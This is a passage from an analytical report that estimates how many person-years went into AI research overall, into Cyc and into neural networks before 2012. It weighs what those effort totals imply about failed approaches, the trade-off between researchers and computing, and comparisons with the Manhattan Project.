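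Recent staff numbers are also partly guesswork. For an analysis of revenue per employee, Epoch AI assumed that staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic were still growing at the average rate of the previous six months, because nobody had reported newer headcounts.

Errors in early headcounts matter much less. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gives Anthropic 85 staff at the start of 2023, less than half the number that Contrary Research's growth figure implies for 2022. Using 85 would lower Anthropic's total by about 120 person-years, or less than 2 per cent.

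### Secret projects and forgotten ones

All these comparisons include only projects that left public records. Fitzgerald and colleagues found six projects that were active in 2017 but had no public presence until later, and concluded that about as many might be hidden in 2020. They searched mainly in English and used only published information, so they could not have found a classified military project. Nine of the 72 projects they found had known military connections, mostly research grants. Hidden start-ups are probably small and would add little labour, but the survey may have missed a large secret programme, which could change the comparisons.

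Projects that ended are also easy to miss. Between 2017 and 2020, 12 of Baum's 45 projects (27 per cent) became inactive. Several ended when a professor retired or moved to other work. The wider search in 2020 found 25 projects that had been active in 2017 but that Baum had missed, and 24 of them were still active.

That survival rate is suspiciously high. If the newly found projects had ended at the same rate as Baum's, 24 survivors would imply about 33 projects in 2017, and the search would have found only one of the nine that ended. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought such gaps unlikely, because company profiles and code usually stay online after the work stops. The newly found projects may also have lasted longer because most were private companies, which don't depend on a professor's career, but projects are also easier to find when someone is updating their websites.

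The projects in the comparison table are much less typical than those in the survey. Nearly all of them lasted for decades, received a large public budget or achieved something famous, which is why there is enough evidence to estimate their labour. In the survey, 53 of the 72 projects had about 15 full-time staff or fewer, and many of those will leave too little evidence for such an estimate.

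## What effort totals can show about an approach to AI

Most work on AI has happened in projects too small or too poorly recorded to estimate individually, so a total for the whole field has to come from counts of researchers and papers. Those counts suggest that people had spent between half a million and three million person-years on AI by the end of 2025, most of them after 2012. Cyc received about 1,600 person-years. It is harder to say whether Cyc's failure counts against writing knowledge by hand, because an approach needs more than labour.

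### The whole field's labour

In 2014, Muehlhauser and Sinick measured AI as a share of computer science. A database that misses many AI papers probably misses many other computing papers too, so the share should be more reliable than the count of AI papers or of all computing papers. Their main database listed machine learning, computer vision and language processing separately from AI, and the last column includes them.

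| Measure | AI alone | With the three related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | 8% | 13% |
| Publications, 2005–10 | 10% | 20% |
| Leading conferences | 10% | 16% |
| Authors | 16% | 39% |
| US National Science Foundation funding, 2011 | 9% | |
| Turing Awards | 13% | |
| Organisations | 63% | 192% |

They settled on about 10 per cent and gave little weight to the puzzling figure for organisations. Ten per cent is probably too low, because the three related subjects now make up much of AI. Twenty per cent may be too high, since some papers appear under several headings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses another database, reports that AI made up 40.9 per cent of computer science papers in 2024.

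Converting shares to person-years requires an estimate of the number of researchers in each year. niplav started with the 10 to 12 people who attended the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where the field got its name, and multiplied by four or five to include people who weren't there. niplav then assumed that the number grew by 8 to 15 per cent in an ordinary year and by 15 to 40 per cent a year from 2012. For the slumps of 1974–80 and 1987–93, known as AI winters, the assumed yearly change was between a 5 per cent fall and a 10 per cent rise. A computer program drew values from these ranges many times and added up the years. The total came to between 150,000 and 5.4 million researcher-years, with a mean of 1.7 million.

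Using the middle value of each range gives a much lower total than the mean. The field then starts with 49 researchers and grows by 11.4 per cent a year in ordinary years, 2.2 per cent in the slumps and 26.9 per cent from 2012, reaching 7,500 researchers in 2012 and 166,000 in 2025. The total is about 830,000 person-years, nine-tenths of them from 2012 onwards. The next table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

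| Change to the central values | Researchers in 2025 | Total (million person-years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 166,000 | 0.83 |
| 15% growth from 2012 | 46,000 | 0.37 |
| 40% growth from 2012 | 596,000 | 2.1 |
| 8% growth in ordinary years before 2012 | 42,000 | 0.22 |
| 15% growth in ordinary years before 2012 | 661,000 | 3.2 |
| No slumps | 468,000 | 2.3 |

Because growth compounds, a high rate raises the total far more than a low rate lowers it. Slower growth before 2012 lowers the total by 0.6 million person-years, and faster growth raises it by 2.4 million. A minority of very high results therefore pulls the mean up to twice the central total. Few people worked in the field before 2012, but the growth rate in that period matters more than the rate since because it applies to 44 years instead of 13.

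The central values are almost certainly too low for the early decades. They put the world total for 1984 to 1988 at about 3,700 person-years. American federal funding for AI in those years was $1,046 million, enough to pay for about 6,700 person-years at MCC's cost of $155,000 each, and Japan and Britain were also running large programmes. The central values may also exaggerate the slumps. Muehlhauser and Sinick found that AI publications at least doubled every five years from 1965 to 1995, through both slumps. Growth then slowed to about 50 per cent every five years, or 8 per cent a year. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* gives a similar rate, 9 per cent a year over two decades, for the part of the National Science Foundation's budget that includes AI.

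Current headcounts don't help much in choosing between the rows, because they count different people. Stanford HAI's figures add up to about 523,000 AI authors and inventors in 21 countries in 2025, excluding China. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) gives China 30,000 AI researchers and says this is far more than rival countries have, yet Stanford HAI lists 220,520 people in the United States alone, so the two clearly use very different definitions. Asia Business Daily reported on a narrower study of about 200,000 researchers who wrote some 96,000 papers between 2015 and 2024.

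*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counted computer scientists who post papers on the website arXiv. It found about 156,000 active authors in 2021 and 309,000 in 2025, a rise of 19 per cent a year. If half of the 2025 authors worked on AI, there would be about 154,000 AI authors, close to the central value of 166,000. But more than half of the 2021 authors posted nothing in 2025, and about two-thirds of the 2025 authors had first posted after 2021. Many of these people may do research only occasionally, so one author often represents much less work than one full-time researcher.

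Counting papers gives another estimate of the total. Li and colleagues found that the average active author produced about half a paper a year in 2023–25, with each paper divided equally among its authors. If authors spend half their working time on research, each paper takes about one person-year. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers 496,577 papers from 41 conferences and 146 journals between 1990 and 2021, which at that rate would have taken about 500,000 person-years. niplav's central values give 334,000 for the same period.

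A wider definition of an AI paper gives a much larger total. Stanford HAI counts 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. If the number rose at a steady rate, there were about 2 million papers in those twelve years, and they took about 2 million person-years, or 1 million if authors gave a quarter of their time. niplav's central values give 580,000 person-years. The number of papers grew by only 9 per cent a year, far below the 27 per cent in niplav's model. The model probably has too few researchers in 2012 and too much growth afterwards, and the two errors partly cancel.

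The range of half a million to three million person-years is therefore graded as inferred, and much of its width comes from the choice of what counts as AI research. Cyc's 1,600 person-years are about 0.2 per cent of niplav's central total and 0.1 per cent of the mean. Comparing Cyc with the field before 2012 is fairer, because most of the field's labour came after interest had shifted to trained networks. Cyc had received about 1,000 person-years by the end of 2011, or 1.4 per cent of the field's 71,000 under the central values. If the field was twice as large in those years, Cyc's share was 0.7 per cent.

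### Two arguments from failure

People draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of total. Some argue that an approach that failed despite great effort is probably wrong. Others reply that it never received enough effort.

The disagreement comes down to one quantity. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone tries, that an approach can reach its goal at all. Let *s* be the chance that the effort spent would have been enough if the approach can work. After a failure, the probability that it can work falls to

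*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

The critic's argument depends on *s* being close to 1, and the defender's depends on it being close to 0. Suppose *p* is 50 per cent and an approach has received 1,600 person-years of work, as Cyc did. The table shows the result for three beliefs about the effort needed. Each belief is a range of person-years in which every tenfold step is equally likely.

| Effort needed, if the approach can work (person-years) | *s* | Probability that it can work, after the failure |
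|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | 60% | 28% |
| 100 to 1,000,000 | 30% | 41% |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | 0% | 50% |

A failure after 1,600 person-years is fairly strong evidence in the top row but no evidence in the bottom one. When the effort needed is so uncertain, a failure after more labour isn't much stronger evidence. A failure after 16,000 person-years, ten times as much, would lower the figure in the middle row only from 41 to 31 per cent.

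*s* depends on the effort needed, the quality of the work, the speed of the computers and whether some other discovery had to come first. Each side has to assume something about all four.

| | "It had great effort and failed, so it is probably wrong" | "It never had enough effort" |
|---|---|---|
| Effort needed | No more than people spent | More than people spent, by an amount that a defender can estimate |
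| Quality | Capable people tried good versions of the idea | The work was good enough for its results to point towards success |
| Computing | The machines were fast enough | The main shortage was labour, not machines |
| Timing | No essential idea or data was missing | More people would have found what was missing |

Defenders of an approach to AI can say that a failed project needed more effort, however much it received. This claim means little unless someone states in advance how much more effort is needed and what should improve along the way.

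### Hand-built knowledge

Cyc's supporters can point out that it never received the effort its founder asked for. The 1983 forecast was 1,000 to 3,000 person-years, but after 38 years only about 800 to 1,050 had gone into the original aim.

The trial went far beyond the plan in the number of entries, though. Lenat expected Cyc to start learning for itself at about a million entries, and it has about 30 million. The labour forecast only served to predict when the entries would exist, so the number of entries is the better test. Anyone defending the approach now needs a new estimate of how many entries are required, and a reason to believe it. It would also help to show that Cyc learned more for itself at 30 million entries than at one million, but no published result shows this.

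Slow computers cannot explain much of the failure either. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) describes computing resources as doubling roughly every two years. At that rate, they grew about 500,000-fold from 1984 to 2022 (19 doublings). Cyc's general reasoning program was still too slow to be useful, because the number of possible chains of reasoning grew faster than the machines' ability to check them.

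It is harder to rule out the quality of the work as the cause of Cyc's problems, since one man led the project for almost four decades and a different design might have done better. But the companies that built expert systems for DARPA in the 1980s also found that adding rules did not get easier as the systems grew, and the Fifth Generation project put 2,000 to 3,500 person-years into logical inference without producing a generally intelligent program. These results make it less likely that Cyc's management was the whole problem, although the projects can't be counted as one long trial because they had different aims and repeated much of one another's work.

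The best defence of Cyc's approach is that it was tried too early. Cyc was supposed to learn by reading, and for most of the project's history no program could read well. Language models can now turn English into logical statements far faster than Cyc's staff could, so the labour needed to build a large store of checked knowledge may have fallen a great deal. The record is therefore strong evidence against Lenat's original claim that a few million hand-written statements would enable a machine to learn the rest, but weak evidence against combining written logic with a trained network, which hardly anyone could try properly before the 2020s.

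### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks are the standard example of an approach that people wrongly gave up on. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) says that an earlier consensus largely discarded today's dominant approach, which then remained a minority programme for decades. The approach returned in 2012 with AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs much more accurately than its competitors.

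Nobody seems to have measured how much labour neural networks received before 2012. A very rough estimate can be based on the membership of the International Neural Network Society, which was more than 2,000 when Muehlhauser and Sinick checked. If 2,000 people had given the subject a quarter of their time for the 25 years before 2012, that would come to 12,500 person-years. The true figure could easily be a third of that or twice as much, but even the low end, about 4,000, is more than Cyc has received.

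In 2005 a critic could therefore have made the same case against neural networks as against Cyc, and with a larger total, but would have been wrong, mainly because neural networks later had more computing power and data. AlexNet's 2012 paper has three authors. They used a training method that had been well known since 1986, but they also had about 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics chips, originally designed for video games. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew about 8,000-fold between 1986 and 2012.

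The defender would have been right that neural networks deserved more time, but wrong if they blamed a shortage of researchers. Twice as many researchers in 1995 would probably have found some useful techniques sooner, but they would still have lacked the chips and the photographs. Labour did matter for labelling the photographs. Thousands of people did that work, most of them paid online workers, and a count of neural network researchers would leave them out.

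Supporters of other neglected ideas often cite the history of neural networks, which shows that decades of disappointment can end suddenly. It offers little evidence of how often that happens, because people remember the abandoned approaches that came back and forget the rest. Neural networks were also held back by a shortage of computing power that eased each year. Cyc benefited from the same growth in computing but did not have a similar breakthrough.

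The success of neural networks has made it harder to find out whether other methods could work. Lu and colleagues studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unequally attention was divided among keywords, on a scale where 0 means perfectly equal. Inequality was stable until the transformer appeared in 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Authors changed subfield 919,000 times, and 54 per cent of those moves were into AI. Lu and colleagues also counted new and abandoned nouns in abstracts as a crude measure of how many ideas were in use, though a new noun can describe an old method. Each breakthrough brought a burst of new nouns followed by a steeper decline.

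An approach that receives a small share of AI research can still receive a lot of labour. Stanford HAI lists 20,590 papers on knowledge-based systems and 11,500 on logic and reasoning in 2024, compared with 195,890 on machine learning, with some papers counted under several headings. If each paper took one person-year, knowledge-based systems received about 20,000 person-years in 2024 alone, more than ten times Cyc's lifetime total. Many of these papers probably apply known methods or combine them with neural networks, so fewer than 20,000 person-years probably went into searching for an alternative to deep learning. No one has counted how many did, and someone who argues that deep learning is necessary because people have tried everything else would need that number.

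### Whether more researchers bring more progress

Both arguments assume that more labour would have brought more progress. In technology as a whole, each researcher now seems to contribute less than before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. The most obvious explanation is that people find the easy ideas first. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AI research probably follows the same pattern.

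Douglas and Verstyuk modelled progress in AI from American data on computing, *K*, and the number of people in relevant jobs, *L*:

output = *A* × *K*^0.2 × *L*^0.8

Here *A* is a constant that covers everything else. The exponents come from the finances of research organisations, which pay out about 80 per cent of the value they add as wages. They were not adjusted to fit the results. Doubling the number of researchers raises output by 74 per cent, while doubling computing raises it by only 15 per cent. But computing doubles five times in a decade, and five increases of 15 per cent double output. That matches the long-run growth of AI papers and patents, which doubled about every ten years.

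Papers are a doubtful measure of progress, because more authors write more papers whether or not they discover anything. Li and colleagues attribute 98.9 per cent of the growth in computer science papers from 2022 to 2025 to an increase in the number of authors. Scores on AI tests, which are closer to what most people mean by progress, doubled every two and a half to three years in Douglas and Verstyuk's data. The exponent for labour also looks too high for a frontier laboratory. Staff received 26 per cent of what Anthropic spent on personnel and computing in the first half of 2026. With an exponent of 0.26, doubling the staff would raise output by about 20 per cent.

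Whitfill and Wu studied the laboratories directly to find out whether a company that is short of computing can make up for it with more researchers. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies increase computing per employee when pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. A value above 1 means that labour and computing can readily replace each other, and a value near 0 means that each is of little use without the other.

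The data had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. The estimate of σ was 2.58 when computing was measured as a plain quantity. It was −0.10 when computing was measured by how many experiments close in size to the company's largest models its research computing could run. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

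The results conflict because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to pay. A given amount of computing became much cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at that scale became more expensive. The next table shows what extra staff would achieve with computing held fixed, if labour and computing start with equal weight and people never duplicate one another's work. The middle column uses the value that *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed, which is also built into Douglas and Verstyuk's formula.

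| Increase in staff | Research effort at σ = 2.58 | At σ = 1 | At σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | No change |
| 10 times | 4.6 times | 3.2 times | No change |
| 100 times | 35 times | 10 times | No change |

Whether σ is 1 or 2.58 hardly matters when staff doubles, but it matters a great deal for the enormous increase in labour that AI researchers could supply.

The data cannot show which column is right. No company publishes how much computing it uses for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that every laboratory used one-third as much for research as for training in every year. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The assumption also holds the number of large experiments constant, as they acknowledge, so the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. The higher estimate is also less secure than it looks. They say all their checks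 gave similar results, but when they calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the value that separates substitutes from complements.

How much extra researchers help probably depends on the kind of work. Testing an idea on a small model takes little computing, so more researchers can run more tests. But when an idea works only at full scale, extra staff have to wait for machines. Neural networks before 2012 were closer to the right-hand column, because the method gave its best results only with more data and faster chips than anyone had. The study also ends in 2024, before AI systems did much of the laboratories' research and before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

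### When a massive programme helps

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of achieving progress through large amounts of labour and money. Its workforce peaked at about 130,000 in 1944, mostly construction workers and operators of the plants that made material for the bombs. If the workforce rose steadily to that peak over two years and averaged 110,000 for the next year and a quarter, the project used about 270,000 person-years. That is six times what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together will have used by the end of 2026.

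The comparison is unfair to the laboratories, because the Manhattan Project's total includes the people who built its factories, while the laboratories' totals leave out those who make their chips and build their data centres. Comparing spending avoids this problem. Levin and Maas calculated in 2020 that the bomb's peak share of American national income, about 0.4 per cent, would be roughly $80 billion a year. At Anthropic's costs in early 2026, that would pay for about 11,000 staff and $59 billion of computing. A programme of the same relative cost would therefore directly employ less than a tenth as many people as the Manhattan Project did.

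Levin and Maas thought a programme of that size was effectively beyond private companies, but OpenAI alone has committed $50 billion to computing for 2026. They also took the lack of such spending in 2020 as evidence that nobody yet knew how to use that much money. No AI laboratory then had even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion and could have paid for a convincing plan. They thought AGI most likely still needed more basic research before a large programme could succeed. But they allowed that existing methods might be enough if companies made the networks much larger, or that one unpredictable discovery might suddenly make AGI possible, in which case a massive programme would never be much use. By their reasoning, the spending since then is evidence that larger networks might be enough, though companies also spend on computing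 because customers pay for the current models.

They suggest several signs that a problem is ready for a massive programme. It has a clear list of sub-problems, people can try several solutions at once, and experiments give quick results. Planners also know roughly how much improvement a given amount of money will buy, and much of what they need is equipment, which is easier to buy than a discovery.

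Trained language models had most of these features by 2020. Researchers had found scaling laws, formulas that predict how much more accurately a model will guess the next word with more computing, data and connections. A company could test a change on a small model, use the formulas to judge whether it would help a large one, and then buy the chips. Nothing similar existed for neural networks in 1995, and the machines that extra money could have bought were thousands of times too slow.

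Levin and Maas give Strategic Computing as their example of a programme that started too early. They say DARPA had only a primitive understanding of the goal and misjudged how close it was. This fairly describes the plan for a general-purpose expert system, which depended on rules becoming much faster to write. But the programme spent about $100 million a year, while an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, at 0.4 per cent of American national income, would have spent about $16 billion. Strategic Computing therefore can't show what a massive effort would have achieved in the 1980s.

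Cyc had some of the signs and lacked others. Many people could write entries at the same time, and more money would have bought more entries. But no formula linked the number of entries to the ability to learn, and no quick test could have supplied one. Lenat's staff had to write for a decade before they could find out whether the first million entries were enough. A team ten times as large might have learned the answer sooner, but in Cycorp's experience bigger teams usually got less done.
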